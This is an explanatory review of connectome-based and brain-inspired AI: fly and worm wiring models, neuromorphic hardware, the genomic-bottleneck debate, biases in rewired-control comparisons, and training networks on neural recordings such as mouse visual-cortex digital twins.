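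The team also did not test a rewired network with shuffled synapse counts and signs, so it is unclear whether the further improvement from 11.00 to 8.29 depends on the fly's particular values. FlyGM treats the transmitters glutamate and histamine as excitatory, whereas flyvis treats them as inhibitory, with a few exceptions based on the target cell's receptors. If flyvis is right, many of the signs that gave FlyGM this improvement were wrong, which is some reason to doubt that it depends on the fly's particular values.

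Jin and colleagues also compared FlyGM with five standard designs for networks that operate on graphs. The best earned an average reward of 145, compared with 334 for FlyGM. But memory limits restricted these designs to 4 to 16 numbers per neuron instead of 32, so they had less capacity. FlyGM also needs more memory and more computation per step than a conventional controller. It learned to imitate its teacher in fewer updates, but each update takes more computation.

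### Fixed reservoirs and "liquid" networks

A developer can also leave the whole network fixed and train only a final layer that reads its activity. Engineers call the fixed network a reservoir. It turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity, and if the patterns differ enough, the final layer can distinguish the inputs with a simple weighted sum.

*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) did this with the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Ye fed images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST benchmark into the visual neurons and trained a weighted sum of the activity of 554 neurons to name the digit. It was right 86.91% of the time. A weighted sum of the raw pixels, with no brain in between, typically scores about 90%, so the fly's network did not improve accuracy. Storing the neurons' states in a cruder number format suppressed 62.6% of the spikes and badly distorted the network's activity,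 yet accuracy rose slightly, to 87.82%. Accuracy on this task is therefore very weak evidence about whether the fly's wiring is useful. Ye also did not test a rewired control.

"Liquid" networks borrow from the worm *C. elegans* more loosely. Their units imitate its non-spiking neurons, whose speed of response depends on their input:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I) × (A − x)

When the input I makes f larger, the unit's state x moves towards the value A more quickly. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues used 19 such units, with 253 synapses, to keep a car in its lane, after a conventional convolutional network had processed the camera images. The team arranged the units in four layers, from sensory to motor, as in some worm circuits, but drew the individual connections at random within design rules, so the control circuit's small size did not come from copying a connectome.

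### Running a connectome on special chips

Fly connectomes suit neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2, which place memory beside the processors and send signals only when a neuron spikes. Graphics processors are fastest at large, regular blocks of arithmetic, but a brain's connections are sparse and irregular.

In a test by Wang and colleagues, a standard simulator took 4.4 seconds to compute one second of the fly brain's response to sugar. Loihi 2 chips took 0.054 seconds, which is about 80 times faster. But only 0.3% of the neurons were active in that test. When every neuron fired 40 times a second, the chips were 2.4 times faster than the simulator.

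Ye ran the larger male connectome on a single inexpensive FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. Simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 87 milliseconds on average for the digit images and 108 milliseconds for an all-white image. The chip is therefore fast enough for a robot to use the network in real time under most conditions.

These results concern speed. Supporters of neuromorphic chips also expect them to save energy, but Ye does not report measuring power, and Wang and colleagues base their argument on running time.

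### Whether an adult's wiring is the right thing to copy

An adult connectome combines the structure an animal was born with and changes from its experience, so a developer who copies it also copies whatever that animal happened to learn. This problem applies to FlyGM, which copies one particular fly. Flyvis largely avoids it because its developers assumed that every column of the eye has the same circuit. They stored only 2,355 synapse counts and 604 signs, and repeated them across the visual field to produce 1.5 million connections.

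Gradient descent sets both models' parameters, which then stay fixed, so neither model includes the fly's own way of learning. A connectome shows where a fly's dopamine neurons connect, but not when or by how much their signals change a synapse.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that developers should look to the genome instead. Many animals can walk, see or hunt soon after birth, which means that much of their ability must be innate. But the genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. In his view, the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, and evolution has selected rules that produce useful circuits.

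A rough calculation shows the size of the bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses in the human brain. Identifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of every synapse would take 3.6 × 10¹⁶ bits, six million times the genome's capacity. The fly's 25.6 million connections, at about 17 bits each, would take 440 million bits, and the 180 million letters of its genome hold 360 million. Genome capacity alone therefore barely constrains the wiring of the fly, the species on which most of these experiments depend.

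In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador, Fellous and colleagues compare the usual practice of starting a network from random weights to building an organism from a random genome. They note that visual cortex has edge detectors before any task-specific learning begins. They propose searching for compact rules that generate good starting networks, which they hope would need much less data.

One reply to Zador is that developers already have a substitute for evolution. They train a large model once and then adapt copies of it to particular tasks, so only the first training run starts from random weights. Zador could answer that a trained model is not compact like a genome. Its weights may preserve details of the training data that a genome would have to discard, and having to discard them might be why innate circuits are so general.

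Another reply is that the bottleneck is a limitation of DNA. A computer can copy billions of weights exactly, so compression is useful only if it improves learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a broader case against built-in structure in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argues that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human insights into how minds work.

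### AI's record without connectomes

Zador and colleagues claim that the major leaps in AI originated in neuroscience. The claim is strongest for convolutional networks, which followed from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. It is weaker for reinforcement learning because, as they acknowledge, Sutton and Andrew Barto arrived independently at the error signal that Wolfram Schultz found in dopamine neurons.

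The link to neuroscience is even weaker for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Engineers developed its attention mechanism to help translation software select the relevant words in a sentence, although Zador and colleagues say that it draws on how the cortex allocates its resources to what is relevant. The transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper, also dropped recurrence, the feedback loops common in brains, which allowed much more of the training to run in parallel. Most of its inventors worked at Google, which counts against Zador and colleagues' claim that industry scaled the major architectural ideas but did not generate them.

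None of these ideas came from a connectome. The first map of an adult fly's brain appeared in 2024, when language models could already pass professional examinations and write working code. AI has therefore advanced a long way without copying any brain's wiring. The wiring may still be useful, since for most of that period the only connectome of an adult animal's whole nervous system was the worm's. But a connectome-based design has to outperform conventional AI, which is improving quickly, and FlyGM's conventional baseline was a plain four-layer network.

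### The case that brains could still fix AI's weaknesses

*NeuroAI and Beyond* came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 with about 70 researchers and programme managers. Zador and colleagues accept that scaling may continue to bring gains, but they identify three weaknesses that they think scaling alone is unlikely to fix.

The first is physical action. Zador and colleagues write that a language model can pass a bar exam, but no machine can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. In animals, the body and brain evolved together, and springy tendons or soft limbs provide some of the control that a robot's controller has to compute. The researchers recommend designing a robot's body and controller together and training robots to predict the results of their own actions.

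The second weakness is that most models stop learning when training ends. Developers can give a model longer inputs or let it look up documents, but Zador and colleagues regard these as workarounds that leave the model's lasting knowledge unchanged. Brains have a fast memory system in the hippocampus and a slow one in the cortex, and the hippocampus replays experiences to the cortex during sleep. Neuromodulators help control this learning, so copying the wiring alone would not reproduce it.

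The workshop's proposals also include layered control. A human reflex steadies the eyes within about 10 milliseconds of a head movement, and the cerebellum recalibrates that reflex over hours or days when someone gets new glasses. A robot could similarly have a flexible layer that learns, on top of simple layers with mathematically proven safety limits. Of the workshop's proposals, this one is the most directly relevant to safety, because the limits could hold even if the learned layer made a mistake. The limits would cover only dangers that engineers can define in advance, such as excessive force.

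The third weakness is energy efficiency. Zador and colleagues say that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, while a brain uses about 20 watts. Over 30 years, a brain would use about 5.3 megawatt-hours, roughly 1/10,000 as much. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because one trained model can serve millions of people. It also leaves out evolution, which Zador and colleagues describe as a form of training.

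To test these ideas, their roadmap includes a coarse digital twin of the mouse brain within five years, a primate twin within ten and a human one within twenty, each with a body. They warn that five-year forecasts in fast-moving fields tend to be optimistic, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. But developers can try most of the principles without waiting for the twins. The evidence for two-speed memory and layered reflexes comes from decades of recordings, lesion studies and behavioural experiments, and a developer can add either to an ordinary network and measure whether it helps.

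## What a wiring diagram leaves undetermined

A connectome supplies only part of what a working model of a brain needs. Shiu and colleagues supplied the rest by giving every neuron the same standard properties, while Lappalainen and colleagues did so by training flyvis, their model of the fly's motion vision, on a task. Either choice affects what the model does, so a result that seems to come from the wiring may come from the numbers the modeller added.

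### What the map leaves out

Electron microscope images show a synapse's location and size. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the images show very little about receptors and ion channels, which help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. The table lists the main omissions.

| Missing property | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Excitability | How much input a neuron needs before it fires |
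| Strength per synapse | How far one incoming spike moves the receiving neuron's voltage |
| Time constants | How quickly a neuron responds to input and how long the effect lasts |
| Electrical synapses | Which cells pass current directly to each other (the simulated fly's escape pathway failed without one) |
| Neuromodulation | How dopamine, neuropeptides and similar chemicals change neurons, including neurons that share no synapse |
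| Plasticity | When synapses change with experience, and by how much |
| Glia | What the brain's non-neuronal cells contribute |

It can be unclear even whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, because some neurons release more than one transmitter. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of starburst amacrine cells, which release both GABA, which is usually inhibitory, and acetylcholine, which is often excitatory.

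### One wiring, three behaviours

Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose A and B inhibit each other, and each receives a constant input that would make it fire 10 times a second on its own. If a and b are their firing rates and w is the strength of the inhibition, the pair settles where

a = max(0, 10 − w × b)

b = max(0, 10 − w × a)

If w is 0.5, both neurons fire steadily at about 6.7 spikes a second, because 10 − 0.5 × 6.7 is about 6.7.

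If w is 2, the neurons could balance at 3.3 spikes a second each, but the balance is unstable. A small increase in A's firing reduces B's by twice as much, which lets A fire faster still. Whichever neuron started ahead ends up firing at 10 spikes a second and the other falls silent, so the pair works as a switch that holds its last setting.

If w stays at 2 but each neuron also becomes less responsive as it fires, A's rate gradually falls. Once it drops below 5, A's inhibition of B falls below 2 × 5 = 10 and no longer cancels B's input. B starts to fire and silences A, which recovers until B becomes less responsive in turn, so the pair produces a rhythm.

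The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases. Only the strength of the synapses and the neurons' tendency to tire have changed.

A pair of mutually inhibiting neurons, known as a half-centre oscillator, helps generate the leech's heartbeat. In *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012) simulated such a pair while varying eight parameters, which set the maximum strengths of various ion currents and synapses. They tried every combination, which gave about 10.3 million versions of the pair, and sorted these into ten groups by their activity, including spiking, silent and asymmetric ones.

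### Different parameters, the same rhythm

The reverse also happens, and Eve Marder's group at Brandeis University has studied it for more than twenty years in the pyloric circuit of crabs and lobsters, which drives rhythmic movements of the stomach. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (Fournier, Alonso and Marder, 2025) models the circuit as three neurons joined by seven inhibitory synapses. The model has 34 conductances, which set how much current each kind of channel can carry. Of these, 27 are intrinsic, meaning they belong to the neurons themselves, and 7 belong to the synapses.

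A search algorithm found 100 sets of conductances that all produce the normal rhythm, in which the three neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Individual conductances differed many-fold between sets. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result from another model of the circuit, in which the rhythms matched closely even though 7 of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range.

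Someone who recorded only the rhythm therefore could not work out the parameters. The hidden differences can still matter when conditions change. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing two seemingly identical circuits, for instance by injecting current, can reveal that they work differently. An emulation could likewise match an animal in every tested condition and then diverge in a new one.

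Fournier and colleagues also tested which parameters the rhythm depends on most. They multiplied either all the intrinsic conductances or all the synaptic ones by random factors and checked how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, changes to the intrinsic conductances disrupted it more easily than changes to the synaptic ones. This is a problem for connectomics, because a synapse count gives at least a rough estimate of a connection's strength but no information about a neuron's ion channels.

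The comparison is not quite even, because it changes 27 conductances in one case and 7 in the other. A smaller test in two of the models changed only two conductances at a time. The rhythm survived in 49–61% of combinations when the pair was a neuron's sodium conductance and one of its potassium conductances, and in 62–94% when the pair was two synapses. But the sodium and potassium conductances tested are also the largest in the cell. Fournier and colleagues caution that circuits dominated by excitation may depend more on their synapses than this one does.

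### What stimulating a worm's neurons revealed

The stimulation experiments in the worm *C. elegans* are the most direct test of how well wiring predicts signal flow. Randi and colleagues tested about two-thirds of all possible pairs of head neurons, using 113 worms. In 1,310 of the 23,433 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough when the first was stimulated to pass a strict statistical test.

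Pairs of neurons with a direct connection were more likely to show a response. But a large fraction of these pairs passed a similar test for having no response, and some pairs with only weak, indirect connections showed strong responses.

Signals can also travel through intermediate neurons, so Randi and colleagues could not just compare responses with synapse counts. They built a simulation from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate the signs of connections, and stimulated the same neurons in the simulation. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the fit had an R² below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

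The researchers then chose the strength and sign of every existing connection to fit the measurements as closely as possible. The fit improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs explain only part of the mismatch, at least under the simulation's simplifying assumptions.

Some of the remaining mismatch comes from signals that bypass the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons do not touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better than the other worms' did, but still not well.

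Stimulating RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing connections, activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that responded in the ordinary worms but not in the mutants. These signals took about as long as the other responses, so a modeller can't treat neuropeptides only as a slow background influence.

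The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than either the connectome's raw synapse counts or the full simulation based on it.

The experiment has limits. The worms were immobile during recording, and the genes researchers had added slowed them to about a seventh of normal speed on average, so their signalling may also differ from that of healthy worms. Wrong assumptions about timing or how neurons respond could have made the simulation less accurate than the wiring allows. Neuropeptides may also matter less in larger brains, where they have further to drift. Researchers have started to map neuropeptide signalling separately, as in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023).

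### How many neurons researchers would have to record

Recordings can supply some of the information missing from a wiring diagram. Suppose a modeller knows how the two neurons in the earlier example connect and that they do not tire, but records only A. If A fires steadily at 6.7 spikes a second, w must be 0.5 and B must also be firing at 6.7. If A fires at 10, B must be silent, but w could be any value above 1. In both cases, recording A is enough to predict B's activity, even though in the second it does not determine w.

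Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem for larger networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). A connectome often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which one occurs, according to the summary of their theory in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*. This is encouraging for research on mice, because researchers can record only a small share of the mouse brain at once.

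Real brains are harder to analyse than the theoretical case because their connectomes contain errors and some of their signals travel outside the wiring. Park and colleagues expect that several explanations may still fit after researchers pool recordings, behaviour and anatomy from many experiments.

### Unfair comparisons with rewired controls

Missing parameters also complicate comparisons with rewired controls, because modellers often adjust the parameters until the real wiring works and then use the same values for the control. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) examines how much this favours the real wiring. It is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

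For example, Shiu and colleagues fitted the strength per synapse using the measured wiring before their feeding test, so some of the shuffled networks that failed might have worked with a different strength.

Liu distinguishes three ways to run such a comparison:

| How the modeller sets the missing parameters | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Tunes them on the real wiring and reuses them for the control | Whether parameters that suit one wiring also suit another |
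| Tunes them separately for each wiring | Which wiring performs better at its best |
| Tunes them separately, but only within the range that measurements of the animal allow | Which wiring performs better with the animal's physiology |

Separate tuning is the right test for an AI developer, who doesn't need the parameters to resemble a fly's. Jin and colleagues trained each of their walking controllers separately, so parameters carried over from the real wiring did not distort their result. A biologist needs the third comparison, which is possible only if someone has measured the relevant property.

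### How large the bias can be

Suppose two wirings are equally good on average, and a modeller keeps only the parameter sets on which the "real" one scores well. Some of those sets will suit that wiring by chance, so it will appear better than the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution, Liu shows that the expected false advantage is

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ(α), where λ(α) = φ(α)/p

- σ is the standard deviation of each wiring's scores.
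- ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores on the same parameter sets.
- p is the share of parameter sets that the modeller keeps.
- α is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average score.
- φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α.

λ(α) is then how far above average the kept sets score, in standard deviations. The factor (1 − ρ) removes the part of that advantage that the two wirings share. If they respond identically to the parameters, ρ is 1 and there is no bias.

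When σ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.8, a modeller who keeps 45% of the parameter sets has α = 0.126, φ(α) = 0.396 and λ(α) = 0.396/0.45 = 0.88. The bias is then 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.88, or about 0.018. A stricter definition of a working model increases this false advantage. If the modeller keeps only the best 10%, λ(α) rises to 1.75 and the bias doubles to 0.035.

Liu measured the bias directly by comparing shuffled networks with each other and labelling one of them "real". Reusing that network's parameters for the others gave it an advantage of 0.015 to 0.184 across all six kinds of shuffle, though one of the six results could be due to chance. Liu had selected parameter sets by a criterion other than the score, so a more general version of the formula is needed. That version's predictions were within 40% of the measured values.

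### Which claims about the fly survive

Liu applied the three comparisons to circuits from the FlyWire map. The table shows how much better the real wiring scored than the control. The scores for learning and direction use different scales, so only scores in the same row can be compared.

| Claim | Tuned on real wiring | Tuned separately | Within measured physiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compass circuit's wiring helps it remember a direction | +0.72 | about +0.61 | no suitable data |
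| Keeping reward and punishment dopamine separate helps learning | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| The Kenyon cells' output wiring helps learning | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The compass circuit tracks which way the fly is heading. Its neurons act as a ring, and a bump of activity on the ring marks the direction. Liu simulated 155 of these neurons with 400 sets of parameters and tested whether the bump would persist in darkness. The bump persisted in 42% of the sets with the real wiring and in none with fully rewired versions. Liu notes that other researchers found a shuffled compass can also hold a direction if each neuron's gain is free to change during training, though not as a bump on a ring.

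The other two claims concern odour learning in the mushroom body. Liu's model learned 60 odours in sequence, each paired with a reward or a punishment, and was scored on how accurately it remembered them at the end. In the real wiring, dopamine neurons for reward and for punishment reach largely different output neurons. Mixing up these connections reduced learning in all three comparisons. The real wiring outperformed the control in 88% of the parameter sets on which it could learn, and the control never outperformed it in the rest.

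The third result depends almost entirely on one unknown number, the share of active Kenyon cells that are α′β′ cells. These are one of three main kinds of Kenyon cell, along with γ and αβ, and make up 17.7% of the total. Liu's control shuffles the cells' outputs across all three kinds, so its performance hardly depends on which kind is active. In the real wiring, the outputs of α′β′ cells are less useful for this task than the others', at least in the model, so performance falls as their share of the active cells rises. The real wiring outperformed the control when that share was below about 15% and did worse than the control when it was above about 22%.

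Biologists have found that α′β′ cells are the most excitable kind, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. But the model with the real wiring learned well on only 26 of the 105 parameter sets above that level. A modeller who tunes the parameters until the model learns will usually end up below 17.7%, where the real wiring does better than the alternatives. Tuning each wiring separately does not solve this, because the fly probably doesn't have the parameters that work best for the real wiring either.

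Published imaging data allow a more precise estimate. An average odour activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. With the cell counts from the connectome, the share of α′β′ cells among active ones is

(0.30 × 917) / (0.30 × 917 + 0.10 × 1,771 + 0.07 × 2,489) = 0.44

When Liu tested shares around this value, the real wiring learned on only 1 of 120 parameter sets, and its memory was close to chance. The shuffled versions learned on 28–34% of the sets. Real flies can learn odours, so something in the model must be wrong or missing. Liu suggests that the model may lack inhibition specific to each cell type. The figure of −0.09 is therefore poor evidence that the fly's wiring is bad for learning, but it does show that the original +0.09 depended on physiology that the fly is unlikely to have.

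Liu found the reversal while exploring the data, then wrote down predictions and repeated the test with new parameter sets. The advantage again changed sign, from +0.12 to −0.07. Only 11 of the new sets both had a realistic share of α′β′ cells and allowed the real wiring to learn. No outside body registered the predictions.

In another version of the model, Liu removed the differences in excitability between the types of Kenyon cell. The α′β′ cells then made up only 2–8% of the active Kenyon cells, and the real wiring performed better. A model that gives every neuron the same properties, as Shiu's does, could therefore favour the real wiring even if nobody tuned it to do so.

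The design of the control also matters. A common method rewires the network, keeping each neuron's number of connections but ignoring distance. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure of neural connectomes* (Salova and Kovács, 2024) found that in mouse cortex, networks rewired this way join neurons 2.6 times further apart, on average, than the real ones. Liu repeated the main tests, swapping connections only between neighbouring neurons. The compass result held, but the Kenyon-cell disadvantage shrank from about −0.07 with ordinary rewiring to −0.03.

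### The mirrored fly eye

Liu used Flyvis to check the comparison itself, with a control that should perform almost as well as the real wiring. Liu reflected every connection to the opposite side of the neuron, which is equivalent to rotating the eye's grid of columns by 180 degrees. With the original parameters, this mirrored network responds to a video as the original would to the same video turned upside down. A good solution therefore exists for the mirrored network, in which the neurons keep their parameters and only the decoder that estimates motion reverses its mapping.

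In a fair comparison, the mirrored wiring should perform close to the real wiring and much better than a version with synapse counts scattered across positions, because scattering destroys the patterns that the neurons detect. The table shows the errors (lower is better). A network that always outputs no motion would have an error of 5.77.

| Wiring | Parameters copied from real network | After 2,000 steps of retraining | After 20,000 steps | Known solution |
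|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 | 5.25 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 | 5.36 |
| Scattered | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 | none |

With copied parameters, the mirrored wiring did worse than always reporting no motion. It also did worse than the scattered wiring in all 50 trained versions of flyvis. Retraining reduced its error but did not correct the ranking. Liu continued training one version for 100,000 steps, but by then the real network had become worse and the ranking depended on when in training the networks were compared.

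Retraining is unfair to the control because it starts from the real network's solution, which may be far from the control's. In Liu's simplified model of gradient descent, the extra error in any one direction is multiplied by (1 − ηc)² at each step, where η is the step size and c is the error's curvature in that direction. If ηc is 0.00001, 96% of the extra error remains after 2,000 steps and 67% after 20,000. A wiring that needs longer to adapt can therefore look like a bad one. Liu did not measure the curvature in flyvis, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

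Training every wiring from scratch would avoid the problem. Liu tried this with the real connectome, but the trained network's error of 5.59 was worse than that of most of the published versions, so nobody yet has a fair ranking of wirings for flyvis. Until then, a developer should be wary of any claim in favor of a connectome that relies on briefly retraining the real network's parameters on another wiring.

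### Inferring physiology from molecules

A modeller may not need every missing parameter to answer a particular question. Liu checked 52 pairings of a claim with a parameter and found that measuring the parameter more precisely could reverse the result in only two, both involving the share of α′β′ cells. An emulation has to be accurate about far more, because it should reproduce everything the brain does.

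*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes inferring the missing physiology from preserved tissue. Expansion microscopy can show a synapse's size and shape, which proteins it contains and how they are arranged. The proposed system, called a compiler, would learn to translate such images into the parameters of a simulation, with a range of likely values for each parameter.

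To produce the training examples, researchers would have to stimulate neurons or apply drugs in living tissue, record the responses, then preserve the same tissue and image its molecules. If the compiler learned how each type of synapse and neuron behaves, researchers could apply it to a map of a brain whose activity nobody had recorded.

This plan takes advantage of imaging progressing faster than electrical recording. Kording and colleagues say that the scale of electrical recordings doubles about every seven years. They roughly estimate that a dollar bought a billion voxels of expansion microscopy in 2015 and 100 billion with the best system of 2024.

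Some evidence suggests that the translation is possible. For some classes of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the variation in response strength, and the genes a neuron expresses help predict its electrical properties. But no existing dataset combines detailed molecular images with enough tests of living tissue. Kording and colleagues estimate that a useful compiler would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes of synapses and cells, each under several conditions.

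They also give a long list of ways in which the project might fail:

- Several sets of parameters may still fit the same molecular image. Some important details, such as chemical changes to proteins, may escape current antibodies or disappear after death.
- Preserved tissue shows a single moment, while excitability and synaptic strength depend on recent activity and neuromodulators.
- The number of receptors at a synapse does not show how well they work.
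- Structure may predict behaviour in stereotyped circuits but not in the mammalian cortex, where neurons vary more and compensate for one another.
- Preserving, expanding and labelling the tissue may distort the measurements.
- A compiler trained on one brain region or species may fail on another.
- Small errors in many parameters may add up, so that researchers have to recalibrate the whole simulation against recordings.
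- Drifting chemicals and glia may affect the brain in ways that leave little trace in the images.
- Collecting the paired data may be much harder than expected.
- If a simulation fails, researchers may be unable to tell whether the measurements or the model's equations are at fault.

The worm experiments make the concern about drifting chemicals particularly serious. Kording and colleagues hope to account for neuromodulation by varying it in the training experiments and identifying the relevant receptors in the images. This could show how a neuron would respond to a neuropeptide, but we still couldn't tell from a preserved brain how much of the neuropeptide was present at a given moment in life.

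Kording and colleagues, who include Shiu, also warn that the project could become impossible to falsify unless researchers agree on tests in advance. They cite press coverage of the "uploaded" fly as an example of the scepticism that follows without such agreement. They want the compiler to predict the effects of drugs and stimulation not in its training data, first for single synapses, then for neurons and whole circuits.

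They suggest starting with the retina, where researchers can control the light that enters, record the spikes that leave, and already know the cell types well. They say that if the method fails there, the programme fails. They also propose using the worm to test whether adding molecular labels improves on predictions from the connectome alone. Randi and colleagues' measurements could serve as the benchmark. The wiring-based simulation had an R² below zero, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

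## Using neural recordings to train AI models

A developer can also train an ordinary artificial network on recordings of brain activity. This copies a brain's representations without requiring a connectome or a model of the brain's physiology. Researchers have tried it with data from mice, monkeys and people. It is useful to AI developers only if a network can learn something from the recordings that it couldn't learn more cheaply from images, text or people's answers to questions.

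### The combined loss

Developers call the error that training reduces the loss. The usual way to include brain data is to add a second term to it:

L = L_task + λ L_brain

L_task measures the network's errors on its task, such as naming the object in a photograph. L_brain measures how much the network's internal activity differs from the activity recorded from a brain that received the same input. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the brain term counts.

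Suppose two versions of a network both have a task loss of 0.50, but one has a brain loss of 0.2 and the other 0.6. The total loss is the task loss plus λ times the brain loss. If λ is 0, the totals are equal and training favours neither version. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 0.60 and 0.80, so training favours the more brain-like version. It would still favour that version if its task loss were 0.60, because its total would be 0.70. A large λ can therefore make a network worse at its task.

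One way to calculate L_brain is to have the network predict the recordings through a readout layer:

r̂ᵢ = wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ

Here h(x) is the network's internal activity for the input x, and r̂ᵢ is the predicted response of neuron i. Each neuron has its own weights wᵢ and constant bᵢ, and L_brain is often the squared difference between the predicted and recorded responses. The readout can only compute weighted sums, so the network has to learn features from which such sums can predict the neurons' responses. Training adjusts the network and the readout together, and the developer can discard the readout afterwards.

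Another way is to compare similarities, which needs no readout. If two photographs produce nearly the same pattern of activity in a mouse's neurons, they should also produce nearly the same pattern in the network. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used this loss for each pair of images i and j:

L_brain = [arctanh(Sᵢⱼ network) − arctanh(Sᵢⱼ brain)]²

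S is the similarity of the two patterns, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The arctanh function stretches the ends of this scale, so the penalty is about 14 times larger when the network gives 0.8 and the brain gives 0.9 than when the network gives 0 and the brain gives 0.1.

### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

A sensory digital twin is the extreme case of this idea, trained only on the brain term with no task. The largest example for mouse vision is the model in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, which the MICrONS researchers used to extend their recordings. It has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see of the screen, and the second turns the mouse's running speed and pupil size into a description of its state. The third, a shared core with most of the model's capacity, converts the video and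 this description into visual features. The fourth, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity from the features at one location in the image.

The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice watching natural videos. It then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to four new mice. For comparison, it trained complete models on each new mouse alone.

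The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and the real responses, corrected for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. Models trained on one mouse needed more than an hour of video to exceed a median score of 0.65 in all four animals, while models with the shared core needed less than half an hour. The shared core also improved predictions for all five kinds of image that the researchers had not used in training: still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. For drifting stripes, models with the shared core scored above 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural video, while the single-mouse models needed more than an hour to reach that score.

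Most of the improvement came from more data. Removing the eye-tracking part reduced accuracy by only 2.3%, and removing the part for running and pupil size reduced it by 2.8%.

These scores still leave much unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of explainable variation that a model captures, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42%. In the MICrONS mouse, the twin's median scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across sessions, or about 34% to 58%.

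### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues estimated how long researchers would have to record to capture 80% of the explainable variation. They combined ten studies of visual areas and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = σ(a log t + c)

Here t is the recording time, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. The curve reaches the 80% mark after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It takes 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later area that responds to more complex features. One session with electrode probes lasts three or four hours at most, so reaching the mark in V4 would require implants that stay in place or a method that can return to the same neurons on different days.

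These are best-case estimates. Nearly all the studies used natural images for both training and testing, and they differed in how they prepared their data.

The estimates are also for predicting single neurons. An AI developer would mainly want the core, because it contains the general features. If the core is wrong, it limits every neuron's predictions:

accuracy = R² × σ(a log t + b log R² + c)

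R² is the share of the variation that the core could explain with unlimited data for the readout. If it is 0.6, no amount of recording from a new neuron will raise accuracy above 60%. A poor core also slows learning, because the variation it can't explain acts as noise.

In one mouse dataset, Mineault and colleagues found that the core improved much more slowly with data than the readout (the fitted slopes were 0.15 and 1.13). But researchers can train the core on neurons pooled from many animals, whereas each neuron's readout needs data from that neuron. Digital twins of mouse and monkey vision therefore look feasible with current methods. A human twin is harder to build because researchers rarely record single neurons in human visual cortex, and many different models fit fMRI data equally well.

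### Early attempts to make vision models robust

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. In an example from Mineault and colleagues, a change too small for people to notice makes a network label a chihuahua as a microwave. Because people are robust to such changes, several groups hoped brain data would make networks robust too.

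Li and colleagues recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 while the animals looked at 5,100 greyscale photographs. They trained a standard network to sort small images into ten categories, with the similarity loss as the brain term. At the highest level of random noise, the network classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for a network without the brain term. Its accuracy on clean images fell slightly.

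In control experiments, the network became somewhat more robust even when the team shuffled the similarities between images, so that they no longer matched the mouse's, or used similarities from another artificial network. The mouse data helped more than either, but only after the team cleaned it up with a predictive model, in effect a small digital twin. The cleanup was needed because neurons respond so variably to the same image. Similarities from single viewings had a correlation of only 0.39 with those averaged over repeated viewings, while the model's similarities reached 0.73.

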